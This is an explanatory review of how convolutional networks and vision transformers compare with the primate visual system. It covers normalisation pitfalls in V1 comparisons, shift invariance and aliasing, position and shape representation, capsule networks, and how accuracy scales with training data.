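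In November he traced the lead to a choice about how to prepare the data, in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*. Every voxel has its own typical level of response, and leaving these levels in the data can outweigh the differences between images. Suppose three voxels have typical levels of 0, 10 and 20. One photograph changes them by +1, −1 and 0, and another by −1, +1 and 0. The changes are exact opposites, so the correlation distance between them is 2, the largest possible. With the typical levels included, the patterns are (1, 9, 20) and (−1, 11, 20), and the distance falls to about 0.015. The remaining differences mostly reflect how strongly each photograph drives the whole area, which in V1 depends largely on contrast. Overall response strength also dominated the untrained network's distances, more than it did the trained network's,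 and this produced the untrained network's apparent advantage.

Subtracting each voxel's average for the scanning session cut the lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger then analysed the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has scans of eight people. With the dataset's standard preparation, none of 28 analyses clearly favoured the untrained network. With unprepared data, only one did, and it was the kind he had used originally. He had predicted this before loading those data, which makes the explanation much more convincing.

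Linear encoding avoids the problem because the constant b in the formula absorbs each voxel's typical level. With this method, the trained network did better than the untrained one in V1 for all eight people, with a typical correlation of 0.395 against 0.342. A simple baseline made of local brightness and contrast beat both, at 0.417, so V1 scans of this kind are a poor test of learning rules.

These corrections do not overturn Kazemian and colleagues' result, because that study used linear encoding and much wider networks. Leutenegger's CNN had only 32 feature maps in the layer he compared with V1. His evidence is also limited because 24 of his 88 advance predictions failed, and he already knew some of the results when he ran the main analysis. The advantage of backpropagation over no training in the lateral occipital complex is small, but it remained when the resolution changed and appeared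 again in the larger dataset.

### Does the brain show signs of backpropagation?

A more direct approach is to look for the learning signals themselves. If the brain used something like backpropagation, errors would travel from later areas back to earlier ones, and recordings might show them. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues tested this in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (May 2026). They showed photographs to a small DINOv3, calculated the activity and the gradients at each layer, and used linear encoding to predict fMRI and MEG signals from the activity and from the gradients.

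The gradients predicted brain activity and explained some variation that the network's ordinary activity did not, mainly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. Results for the last layer were similar in seven other networks, including two CNNs.

The timing of the matches did not fit backpropagation, however. If the brain followed the steps of backpropagation, the gradients of deep layers would match its activity earlier than those of shallow layers, and all of them would match after the forward pass. In the MEG recordings, the gradients of all layers matched best at the same moment, which was also when the last layer's ordinary activity matched best. The locations did not fit either. Ordinary activity in shallow layers best matched areas near V1, as expected, but the gradients of shallow layers tended to match areas further from V1. That reversal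 was weak, with a correlation of −0.27.

The result is evidence against the brain running this particular form of backpropagation, but weaker evidence against error-driven learning in general. The volunteers were only looking at pictures, and the gradients came from the network's own training objective, which the brain may not share. The team also had to compress about four million gradient values per image into 300 before the comparison. Scanners average over large numbers of neurons and cannot separate the cortical layers, where feedforward and feedback signals largely arrive at different depths. Recordings from individual cortical layers in animals learning a visual task would be a fairer test.

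## What do the networks represent about position and shape?

The ventral stream represents where objects are and how their parts fit together, but a network could learn to name objects without representing either. CNNs also hold a good deal of information about position, although the labels they give can change when an image shifts by a single pixel. They represent overall shape less well, and the best results on shape now come from vision transformers and new training methods.

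### Equivariance, invariance and aliasing

A response is equivariant if it moves with the object, and invariant if it stays the same. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, writes the two properties as

equivariance: f(S(x)) = S(f(x))

invariance: f(S(x)) = f(x),

where x is an image, S shifts it, and f is a network or one of its layers. Reaching for a cup requires an equivariant signal, because the answer has to change when the cup moves. Naming the cup requires an invariant one.

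A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so it is equivariant to translation except near the image's border. Averaging a whole feature map then gives a translation-invariant number, since an average does not depend on the order of the values. Many modern CNNs end with this step, called global average pooling, so they ought to recognise an object equally well anywhere in the image.

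When a layer has a stride greater than one, its output may not shift with its input. For example, taking the maximum of each successive pair in the signal 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 gives 0,1,0,1. If the signal shifts by one place, with the last value moving to the front, the pairs group different values and the result is 1,1,1,1. The output has neither shifted with the signal nor stayed the same, and its average has doubled.

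| Step | Original signal | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 | 1,0,0,1,1,0,0,1 |
| Maximum of each pair | 0,1,0,1 | 1,1,1,1 |
| Average of that row | 0.5 | 1 |
| Maximum at every position, blurred, then every second value | 0.5,1,0.5,1 | 0.75,0.75,0.75,0.75 |
| Average of that row | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Max pooling with a stride of 2 amounts to taking the maximum at every position, which is equivariant to shifts, and then discarding every second value, which is not. The sampling theorem requires at least two samples per cycle of the finest pattern in a signal. With fewer, fine patterns appear as false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing.

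Zhang tracked the loss of shift equivariance through a version of VGG with five pooling steps. Every layer before the first step was perfectly equivariant. After it, equivariance held only for shifts that were multiples of two pixels. Each later step doubled that number, so after the fifth, equivariance held only for multiples of 32 pixels.

The usual remedy is anti-aliasing, which blurs a signal before discarding samples. The fourth row of the table shows this with the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The two outputs are then closer together and have equal averages. Zhang added such filters to several CNNs trained on ImageNet. In ResNet-50, the share of images that kept the same label after a random shift rose by 2.1 percentage points with the strongest filter, but by only 0.6 points with twice as many layers. Accuracy also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although blurring removes information.

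### How much does a one-pixel shift matter?

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured the effect of one-pixel shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test they cropped a square from each photograph and moved the crop by a pixel. The top prediction of VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121 changed for 5 to 14 per cent of images, depending on the network and who had trained it. In another test they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by a pixel, and the top prediction changed for 11 to 29 per cent of images. People could not see the difference between the two versions.

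Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly placed crops, a common practice, teaches a network to ignore small shifts only in images much like those in the training set, where photographers have tended to frame objects in similar ways. This explains why the shrunken pictures caused more trouble. Anti-aliasing was also only a partial solution in their tests. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) was more hopeful, concluding that CNNs can learn invariance even though their architecture does not guarantee it.

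Later designs changed the sampling step itself. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced a method that chooses which samples to keep based on their values. In the example above, the two possible sets are 0,1,0,1 and 1,1,1,1. A rule that always keeps the set with the larger values picks the second one wherever the signal starts. The method achieves perfect invariance without blurring, but only for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other.

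When a real camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture and something new enters. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested networks on these realistic shifts. They checked whether the network's label stayed the same under the worst one-pixel shift, and whether its internal description of the picture kept the same nearest neighbour among 1,300 pictures of the same category. The networks included two trained on enormous datasets, OpenCLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, and the self-supervised DINOv2, as well as AFC, a CNN redesigned to prevent aliasing.

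| Network | Same label (%) | Same nearest neighbour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.5 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L, a large modern CNN | 94.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 85.4 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 93.5 | 62.4 |
| AFC | 97.3 | 89.8 |

The nearest-neighbour test is severe, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two pictures that are almost equally close. Even so, the table shows that billions of training images have not removed the problem and that the redesigned CNN comes closest to solving it. When the one-pixel shift was random rather than the worst possible, all five networks kept their label at least 94 per cent of the time. Shifman and Weiss also found a fix that needs no retraining. The software scores every possible crop of the picture by a fixed rule and gives the network only the highest-scoring one, so two slightly shifted pictures usually produce the same crop. With this fix, one-pixel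 shifts fooled the networks less than 5 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by about one point.

Small shifts also affect vision transformers, because they change which pixels fall into which patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) redesigned a small transformer and raised the share of predicted labels that stayed the same after a circular shift from 83.7 to 99.2 per cent, without changing accuracy. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) combines the outputs of an unmodified network over several placements of the patch grid. Good remedies exist for both convolutional networks and transformers, but the standard versions that neuroscientists compare with the brain mostly lack them.

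### How a CNN keeps track of position

CNNs represent an object's position in several ways, though sensitivity to one-pixel shifts does not by itself show this. The simplest is equivariance, since the location of activity on a feature map indicates where the feature is in the image. After five halvings of resolution, a 224-pixel image still has a 7×7 grid of positions. A fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, so it can treat the left and right of an image differently.

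The image's border is a less obvious source. To keep a map from shrinking, most CNNs add a rim of zeros before each convolution. Suppose an image is uniformly bright, so that nothing in it reveals position, and a filter adds up each value and its two neighbours:

```
image         1  1  1  1  1  1  1
layer 1       2  3  3  3  3  3  2
layer 2       5  8  9  9  9  8  5
layer 3      13 22 26 27 26 22 13
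```

Zero padding lowers the values at the ends, and this effect spreads one place inward with each layer. After three layers, each unit's value depends on its distance from the nearest edge. A filter that reaches only to the left would mark only the left edge, so a combination of filters can also distinguish the two sides. Islam, Jia and Bruce showed in 2020 that real CNNs contain this position signal. They trained a small readout to predict position maps from the features of networks that had learned only to classify photographs. The readout succeeded with ordinary VGG and ResNet networks, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the zero padding.

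Position affects CNN features even in applications where engineers do not want it to. Some software measures how similar two pictures look by comparing their CNN features. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) found that these features depend on position, so a shift that people would ignore can change the result.

### Position, size and pose in IT

Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo found in 2016 that an object's position, size and pose (the direction it faces) can be estimated more accurately from IT than from V4, although the division into "what" and "where" streams suggests that IT would discard position. They recorded from both areas in macaques that viewed objects on unrelated backgrounds, and estimated each property from a weighted sum of the responses. IT responses also better predicted which properties people found easy or hard to judge. In a CNN trained only to name objects,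 the estimates likewise improved from the lower to the upper layers.

An object's position becomes easier to read out in later stages of a network, even though receptive fields grow. An early neuron responds to an edge at a precise location, whichever object the edge belongs to. When the background is busy, a weighted sum of such neurons cannot separate the outline of a dog from that of a fence. Neurons in later stages respond to the dog, and their receptive fields, though broad and overlapping, differ enough for a weighted sum of their responses to locate it.

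Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, repeated the IT measurement and extended it to newer networks. Position decoded from more than 150 IT recording sites correlated with true position at about 0.60 horizontally and 0.68 vertically. The correlations were 0.84 and 0.87 for VGG-16, 0.81 and 0.85 for ResNet-18, and 0.59 and 0.70 for a large vision transformer. The CNN results show that pooling leaves plenty of information about the position of a single object. Because electrodes sample only a small part of IT, the CNNs' higher correlations do not mean that they represent position better than the brain does.

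Equivariance in one stage of a network can become invariance in the next, as happens with pose. In macaques, neurons in a face-selective area called AL respond alike to the left and right profiles of a head. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues found the same property in CNNs, where it peaks at the first fully connected or average-pooling layer. They attribute this to training on symmetrical objects, which makes the convolutional layers equivariant to reflection, so that a mirrored picture produces roughly mirrored feature maps. A unit that pools over the whole map then gives the same response to the picture and its mirror image.

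One study compared the networks with older recordings of responses to 25 faces, each in five views. An earlier face area best matched the last convolutional layers, while AL, a later face area, best matched the first fully connected layer. The networks needed no training on faces, and one trained specifically to identify faces did not show AL's pattern, so a CNN trained on general objects can be a better model of face areas than one trained on faces. Some pose information still remains in IT, and *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) points out that people can apply a rotation learned with one object to a new one, which would be hard if the brain kept only invariant signals.

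If IT represents position and pose, recognising objects may not be the task that best explains it. Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training some CNNs to estimate spatial properties of objects in computer-generated scenes, such as position and pose, and others to name hundreds of object categories. Networks trained on just a few spatial properties matched the ventral stream about as well as the classifiers did, and the two kinds of network had very similar early and middle layers. Xie and colleagues attribute part of this similarity to the training images, because a network that learns position from objects of different categories has to cope with those differences and so learns something about category. A high neural predictivity score therefore cannot establish that the ventral stream developed for naming objects.

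### An illusion that moves objects

In most pictures, an object appears to be where it is, so a decoder that reads its position from inferior temporal (IT) cortex could be recovering either the object's location in the image or the location the animal perceives. Yakubovskaya and colleagues separated the two with the motion aftereffect, in which a stationary object looks displaced to the left after someone stares at a pattern drifting to the right.

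Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds, with 3-second refreshers later on. They then saw a stationary object for 100 milliseconds and clicked where its centre had been. After rightward motion their clicks moved 0.20 degrees to the left on average, and after leftward motion 0.13 degrees to the right. Vertical judgements did not change. The effect was small relative to the pictures, which spanned about 8 degrees, but it was reliable across images.

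Yakubovskaya and colleagues trained decoders on IT activity recorded before the monkeys viewed the drifting pattern and applied them to activity recorded afterwards. The decoded positions shifted in the same directions as the human reports, although the images had not changed. Because the reports came from people and the recordings from monkeys, the comparison assumes that the monkeys also perceived the illusion.

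None of the standard feedforward, recurrent or video networks that the team tested showed the shift, although they encoded the true position accurately. A feedforward network could not have shown it, because it processes each image separately and gives the same answer whatever came before. The failure of the video networks is more informative. The shift did appear when the team altered the networks' features in the way that adaptation had altered IT. Such a change is therefore sufficient for the illusion, but the result does not explain how a network could acquire that change. The study appeared in *Current Biology* in October 2026, and Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) describes it as a new benchmark for brain-like models.

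### Texture or shape?

People recognise a glass elephant at once, although no elephant is made of glass. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, gave 20 photographs of glass figurines to AlexNet and VGG-19. Neither network named a single one correctly as its first choice. VGG-19 labelled a goose "web site" and an otter "oxygen mask". Of 40 outline drawings it also named none, and only two had the right label among its five best guesses. (Animals can cope with line drawings far outside their experience, a matter for the comparison with newly hatched chicks.)

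Solid black silhouettes were easier. VGG-19's five best guesses included the right label for 20 of 40, so the network did use some information about form. To find out what kind, Baker and colleagues altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised. Rearranging the parts kept most of the local curves but destroyed the overall shape. VGG-19's five best guesses still included the right label for five of the six, while people who saw them for a second named 23 per cent. Giving the original silhouettes a sawtooth edge changed the local curves but kept the overall shape. VGG-19 then got none of the six right, while people named 92 per cent.

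Six pictures is a small sample, and the jagged edges may have resembled something specific in the training set, since VGG-19 often classified them as curly-haired dogs. The opposite results for people and the network still suggest that VGG-19 recognised pieces of contour with little regard for how the pieces fitted together.

Geirhos and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 2019. They used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and counted how often people and networks answered by shape:

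shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Adults had a shape bias of about 0.96, compared with about 0.22 for ResNet-50. Retraining ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which the styles of random paintings replaced the original textures raised its shape bias to about 0.81. The texture preference was evidently not fixed by the architecture.

However, a high shape bias can mislead, because the score can rise without the network getting better at recognizing shape. Suppose a network gives 30 shape answers and 50 texture answers to 100 pictures, and misses the other 20. Its shape bias is 30/80, or 0.38. If training only makes it worse at using texture, so that it gives 30 shape answers and 5 texture answers, the score rises to 0.86.

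The score also doesn't show whether a network lacks shape information or just doesn't use it. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) found separate groups of directions in a network's activity for shape and for texture. The closest matches to a picture from Geirhos and colleagues' test shared its shape when compared using the first group and its texture when compared using the second. The paper notes that the test was fairly easy, because a match only had to belong to the same broad category. The result still indicates that a texture-driven answer can come from how the final layer weighs the features.

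The same may be true of the brain. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a texture bias in macaque IT, based on recordings of responses to new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. If IT favours texture, people's strong preference for shape may arise partly in the areas that use IT's output, and a CNN's texture bias would be weaker evidence than it first appeared that its features differ from IT's.

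*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) attributes reliance on texture to the training data. Its experiments set the probability p that an image's texture agrees with its label. With ten categories, texture carries no information about the label when p is 0.1, and the full 3.3 bits when p is 1. The paper argues that many kinds of model, including transformers, come to depend on texture if it predicts the label very reliably early in training.

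### Training on a child's sequence of image quality

Newborns' vision is blurred, pale and low in contrast, and it improves over months and years. Children born with cataracts miss this early stage, and after surgery some have lasting trouble recognising how features are arranged. Several groups have therefore asked whether poor early vision helps a learner to discover shape.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, combined decades of measurements of sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25. They used these to filter training images, gradually relaxing the filter so that each pass through the images stood for about two months of life. All test images were sharp. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent.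 One version of the new training raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0 per cent. Another reached a shape bias of 0.90, within the human range, with some loss of accuracy.

Contrast mattered most, although earlier work had concentrated on blur. Developing sharpness alone gave a shape bias of 0.41 and developing contrast alone gave 0.73, compared with 0.85 for all three factors together. The benefit shrank when Lu and colleagues shuffled the order of the stages, so the order mattered as well as the variety. The method also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, both CNNs and transformers.

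A harder test used abstract shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.7 per cent of them, and the network with the strongest developmental training identified 36.2 per cent. Two large commercial models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified 15.2 and 21.2 per cent. The trained network's result suggests that its gain in shape bias did not come only from relying less on texture, although it still missed most of the shapes.

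Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, tried a similar sequence without labels. The training images went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and the networks were trained to represent neighbouring video frames similarly. In one set of experiments the networks learned from about 35,000 frames recorded by a camera on a child's head. Compared with standard self-supervised training, the sequence made all four networks tested better at judging which of two things was closer, and it generally made their recognition of corrupted pictures more robust.

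The results for shape were mixed. Shape bias rose from 19.8 to 29.1 per cent in one network and by 4 to 5 percentage points in two others, but barely changed in the fourth. Recognition of silhouettes improved in one network, stayed the same in two and fell from 54.4 to 41.1 per cent in the last. These tests used only three object categories, so the differences are uncertain. Cai and colleagues describe the effect on shape as strong, but their table supports the claims about depth and robustness much better.

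### The arrangement of parts

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that a network cannot pass by suppressing texture. An image generator made pairs of pictures, and the two pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square tiles in different orders. One order might show a wolf and the other an elephant. Local texture is identical in the two pictures, so only the arrangement can distinguish them. A network scores a point only if it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs.

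Among 86 networks, scores on the tile test ranged from almost nothing to nearly the human level. The best were vision transformers trained without labels or by matching pictures with captions. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict the score well. Two transformers of the same size and patch width both labelled about 75 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, but the one trained on labels scored 23.6 per cent on the tile test and the one trained on captions scored 77.8 per cent. Training on stylised pictures, training against adversarial changes and keeping only the most active units all raised shape bias but hardly changed the tile test score.

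To find out how DINOv2 passed the test, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could exchange information. The score collapsed when each patch was limited to patches one or two steps away, especially in the middle layers. It changed little when they blocked nearby patches and allowed only distant ones. CNNs restricted to small receptive fields scored near chance. The test thus measures the ability to combine widely separated parts of an image, which a transformer can do from its first layer but a CNN can do only gradually, over successive layers.

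*What Do Visual Neural Networks Learn?* (2025), a review in the *Annual Review of Vision Science*, is more pessimistic. It gathers cases in which networks fail after changes that people barely notice, such as a few altered pixels or a new background, and succeed after changes that defeat people, such as a random rearrangement of an image's patches. It concludes that the networks have learned fairly low-level cues that work very well on internet photographs and poorly on many other images. The review concerns networks trained to classify such photographs, and their results on the tile test are consistent with its conclusion. However, some networks trained without category labels score high on the test, so not every large network has this weakness.

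### Hinton's objection to pooling

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's designers, called pooling "a big mistake" in an online discussion in 2014. He objected that max pooling preserves the fact that a feature occurs somewhere in a window but discards its exact position. After several rounds of pooling, a network might detect two eyes, a nose and a mouth without representing whether they are arranged as a face. Hinton wanted a representation in which the pose of each part changes with the viewpoint, while the learned relation between part and whole stays fixed.

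Sabour, Frosst and Hinton turned this into a working design, the capsule network, in 2017. A capsule is a small group of units whose output is a list of numbers, or vector. The length of the vector gives the probability that a part is present, and its direction encodes properties such as position, size and tilt. Each capsule i multiplies its output u by a learned matrix W to predict the output of a larger capsule j:

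û(j|i) = W(ij) · u(i).

If the predictions from several parts agree, the network strengthens their connections to the capsule for the whole object and repeats the step a few times. Suppose, considering only height, that the network has learned that the centre of a face lies 3 units above the mouth and level with the nose. A mouth at height 2 and a nose at height 5 both predict a face at height 5, so the face capsule becomes active. If the two are swapped, the mouth predicts 8 and the nose predicts 2, so the face capsule stays inactive. Max pooling over a window that covers both would give the same output in either case.

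Capsules did well on handwritten digits. After training on digits that varied only in position, a capsule network recognised 79 per cent of digits that had also been slightly rotated, stretched or skewed, against 66 per cent for a comparable CNN. On small colour photographs its error rate was 10.6 per cent, much higher than that of the best CNNs at the time. Capsule networks later proved hard to enlarge. Mitterreiter and colleagues reported in 2023 that many capsules in deeper networks become inactive and that the expected tree of parts and wholes does not form. Researchers have since put capsules to a more modest use as models of crowding.

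Pooling may lose less in practice than Hinton feared. Neighbouring units have overlapping receptive fields, so a pattern of activity across many of them can locate a feature more precisely than any single unit can. The accurate readout of position from VGG-16, which has five rounds of max pooling, supports this. But that result concerns the position of one whole object, and the scrambled silhouettes show that VGG-19 made little use of the relations between parts.

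Transformers avoid max pooling, and their patches exchange information according to content. This resembles what capsules were designed to do, but without explicit poses. Transformers' success on the tile test supports Hinton's emphasis on spatial relations. Avoiding pooling is not enough, though, because the transformer trained on labels scored only 23.6 per cent. The training task accounted for most of the difference in scores.

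### Three-dimensional shape

An object's outline changes as it turns, so recognising it from a new side requires some knowledge of its solid form. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues compared people with neural networks on this ability in 2024, using more than 2,000 sets of pictures. The task was to find the odd one out, typically from two pictures of one object at different angles and a third of a different but similar object. People did much better than all the networks tested, including DINOv2 and a network trained on captions. They also spent longer on the difficult sets, whereas a feedforward network does the same amount of processing for each.

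That gap has since closed on this kind of task. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested transformers trained on several photographs of a scene at once to predict where the camera had stood and how far away each surface was. With no training on the odd-one-out task, these networks matched human accuracy, and their responses predicted people's errors and reaction times. Moving animals receive comparable signals about their viewpoint and about depth, so this training is a more plausible model of development than training on a thousand category labels. The result adds to the evidence from the tile test that the training task limits what a network represents about shape.

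These experiments use still pictures, but animals also learn an object's shape from how its surface moves as it turns. *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways* (2026) extends the comparison to 2,520 videos of abstract shapes, each rotating 50 degrees in 400 milliseconds. Texture covers the object and its background, which should make the shape hard to find in any single frame. The project compares networks that process video with human judgements and with recordings from the dorsal and ventral streams of macaques, because one stream alone may not be enough to recover three-dimensional shape from motion.

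## How much training data do the networks use, and what does more data buy?

The leading vision networks now learn from more than a billion images, over a thousand times as many as AlexNet did in 2012. Each tenfold increase has brought a fairly steady gain in accuracy, and the largest training sets have made networks about as good as people at recognising distorted pictures. By most ways of counting, children reach that level after seeing far fewer images.

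### From a million images to billions

For several years after AlexNet, networks and computers grew much faster than training sets. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, noted that researchers still trained even very deep networks on ImageNet's challenge set. They turned instead to JFT-300M, a private Google collection. It and other large collections compare as follows:

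| Collection | Images | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet challenge set | 1.28 million | People, 1,000 categories |
| Full ImageNet | 14 million | People, about 22,000 categories |
| JFT-300M | 300 million | Software, 18,291 categories |
| LVD-1689M | 1.69 billion | None |
| LAION-2B | 2.2 billion | Captions from the web |
| Instagram images for SWAG, a CNN | 3.6 billion | Hashtags |
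| JFT-4B | About 4 billion | Software, about 30,000 categories |

DINOv3 is trained on LVD-1689M, whose images come from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for medical ultrasound. Networks that learn to match pictures with captions train for even longer. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that two leading ones, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs, and the largest Perception Encoder on 86 billion. These totals count a pair each time it is shown, so the number of different images is smaller.

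CNN training sets have also grown. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compares the brain with models that include CNNs pre-trained on 14 million to 2.2 billion images.

### Labels, categories and altered copies

Very large image collections are impractical to label by hand, so Google used software to label JFT-300M from web page and user signals. About 20 per cent of the labels are wrong. Some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses, for example, are labelled "tortoise". The categories are also very uneven, with more than two million images of flowers and 131 of train conductors. Sun and colleagues found that a CNN could still learn useful features from this collection.

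Researchers tested whether the benefit of a larger dataset came from its extra images or its extra categories. They trained one network on 30 million images from 941 categories and another on 30 million images from all 18,291, then adapted each to find and label objects in everyday photographs. The networks scored 31.2 and 31.9 out of 100, so the extra categories contributed little.

How often a network sees each image matters more than how many images it sees. A network that had made 150 passes through ImageNet scored 34.5 on the same test. The other networks had made only four passes through sets of 30 million images, which are about 25 times larger than ImageNet. The comparison is loose because the labels and training schedules differed, but it shows that a small, clean set can train a network well.

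Repeated passes help partly because the software alters each image every time. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on 224-pixel crops from 256-pixel photographs, with or without mirroring, which allows 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each photograph. The versions are very similar, but the network learns from them to give an object the same label when it moves or faces the other way.

Selection matters for unlabelled images too. Siméoni and colleagues chose images automatically from a larger pool and mixed in some from ImageNet.

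### Does accuracy rise with the logarithm of the data?

Sun and colleagues trained the same 101-layer CNN on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images. Performance P grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images N:

P = a + b · log₁₀ N.

The network scored 31.9 on the object-finding test with 30 million images and 36.8 with 300 million, so b is 4.9 and each tenfold increase adds about 5 points. At that rate, the next 5 points would take 3 billion images, and the 5 after that 30 billion. On ImageNet itself, pre-training on JFT-300M raised accuracy more modestly, from 77.5 to 79.2 per cent.

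Sun and colleagues found near-duplicates in JFT of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but removing them changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. The training schedule makes the law harder to interpret, because every subset received four passes. Larger subsets therefore brought more training steps, so the gain reflects more computation as well as more images.

How much a network gains from more data also depends on its size. On the object-finding test, a 152-layer CNN gained 3 points from the larger collection and a 50-layer one gained 1.87. Sun and colleagues suggested that performance had leveled off at 100 million images in earlier research because the networks were too small to benefit from more. The review *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* reports that a 2018 study with Instagram photographs also found that performance grew logarithmically with the amount of data,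 and that network size again appeared to limit the gains.

A logarithmic law cannot hold indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. Suppose a network classifies 70 per cent of images correctly after training on 1 million examples and 80 per cent after 10 million. Under a logarithmic law, its accuracy would reach 100 per cent at 1 billion examples and 110 per cent at 10 billion. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in data would cut the error by a third, giving accuracies of 91 and 94 per cent at those sizes.

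Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, found a power law in CNNs trained on JFT-4B. The loss on new images fell as

L = A · C^(−β),

where C is the computation spent on training and A and β are constants. The best results came from increasing the size of the network and the number of passes together. With large budgets, more than one pass was worthwhile even through 4 billion images. The network with the lowest loss was not always the most accurate on ImageNet afterwards, so a smooth law for loss does not give an exact forecast of accuracy.

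An engineer deciding whether to collect more data needs a curve that predicts results at dataset sizes beyond those used to fit it. Other researchers have tested which curves do this best, and *How much data do you need?* (2024) reports that an S-shaped curve did well in one such comparison. A logarithmic curve fits the range that Sun and colleagues studied well, but it is a poor guide far outside that range.

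### Do CNNs need less data than transformers?

CNNs usually do better than vision transformers when training sets are small, because a transformer has to learn what a CNN's local filters and shared weights build in.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, compared it with enlarged versions of ResNet. With 9 million images from JFT, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used a similar amount of computation, but with 90 million or more it did better. With the full 300 million, transformers needed two to four times less computation than ResNets to reach the same performance. This led many researchers to believe that transformers outperform CNNs when data are plentiful.

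The ResNet design dates from 2015, however, and newer CNNs closed the gap. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a modernised CNN that, after pre-training on the full ImageNet, performed as well as or better than similarly sized Swin transformers, which restrict the exchange of information to local windows. Combining convolution and transformer layers also reduces the data needed. The combined network in *CoAtNet* (2021) reached 88.56 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after pre-training on the full ImageNet, while a pure transformer had reached 88.55 per cent with a pre-training set 23 times larger.

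Smith and colleagues extended the comparison to billions of images. They trained NFNets, a family of pure CNNs, and compared them with published results for transformers that had learned from JFT-3B, a slightly smaller collection. The unit of computation is one hour on one core of a TPU-v4, a Google chip for AI:

| Network | Type | Core hours | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | CNN | 110,000 | 90.3 |
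| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45 |

An additional training technique raised the CNN to 90.4 per cent. The best NFNet without extra data had reached 86.8 per cent, so pre-training on about 3,000 times as many images added 3.6 points. The transformers' core hours are estimates, and the CNN was designed for this chip, but the difference in data needs that was clear at 9 million images had practically disappeared at 4 billion.

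Results from 2025 and 2026 also suggest that pre-training matters more than the type of network. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a pre-trained ResNet-50 with a pre-trained vision transformer on images of the digestive tract. Their accuracy differed little, but every model lost 13 to 17 points on images from a partly independent source. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title using images of cells.

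Self-supervised CNNs at the largest scale are harder to judge, because Meta trained the ConvNeXt versions of DINOv3 to imitate a transformer with 7 billion weights. These models show that a CNN can represent much of what the transformer learned, but not that a CNN could have learned as much from the images alone.

### How many images does a child see?

Suppose a child sees one new image every two seconds for 12 waking hours a day:

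12 × 3,600 / 2 = 21,600 images a day

21,600 × 365 × 5 = 39.4 million images by the age of five.

A common training schedule goes through ImageNet 90 times, which makes 1.28 million × 90 = 115 million presentations, about three times the child's total. But the network sees only 1.28 million different photographs, so by that measure the child has seen 31 times as many. At the child's rate, it would take 214 years to look once at each of DINOv3's training images.

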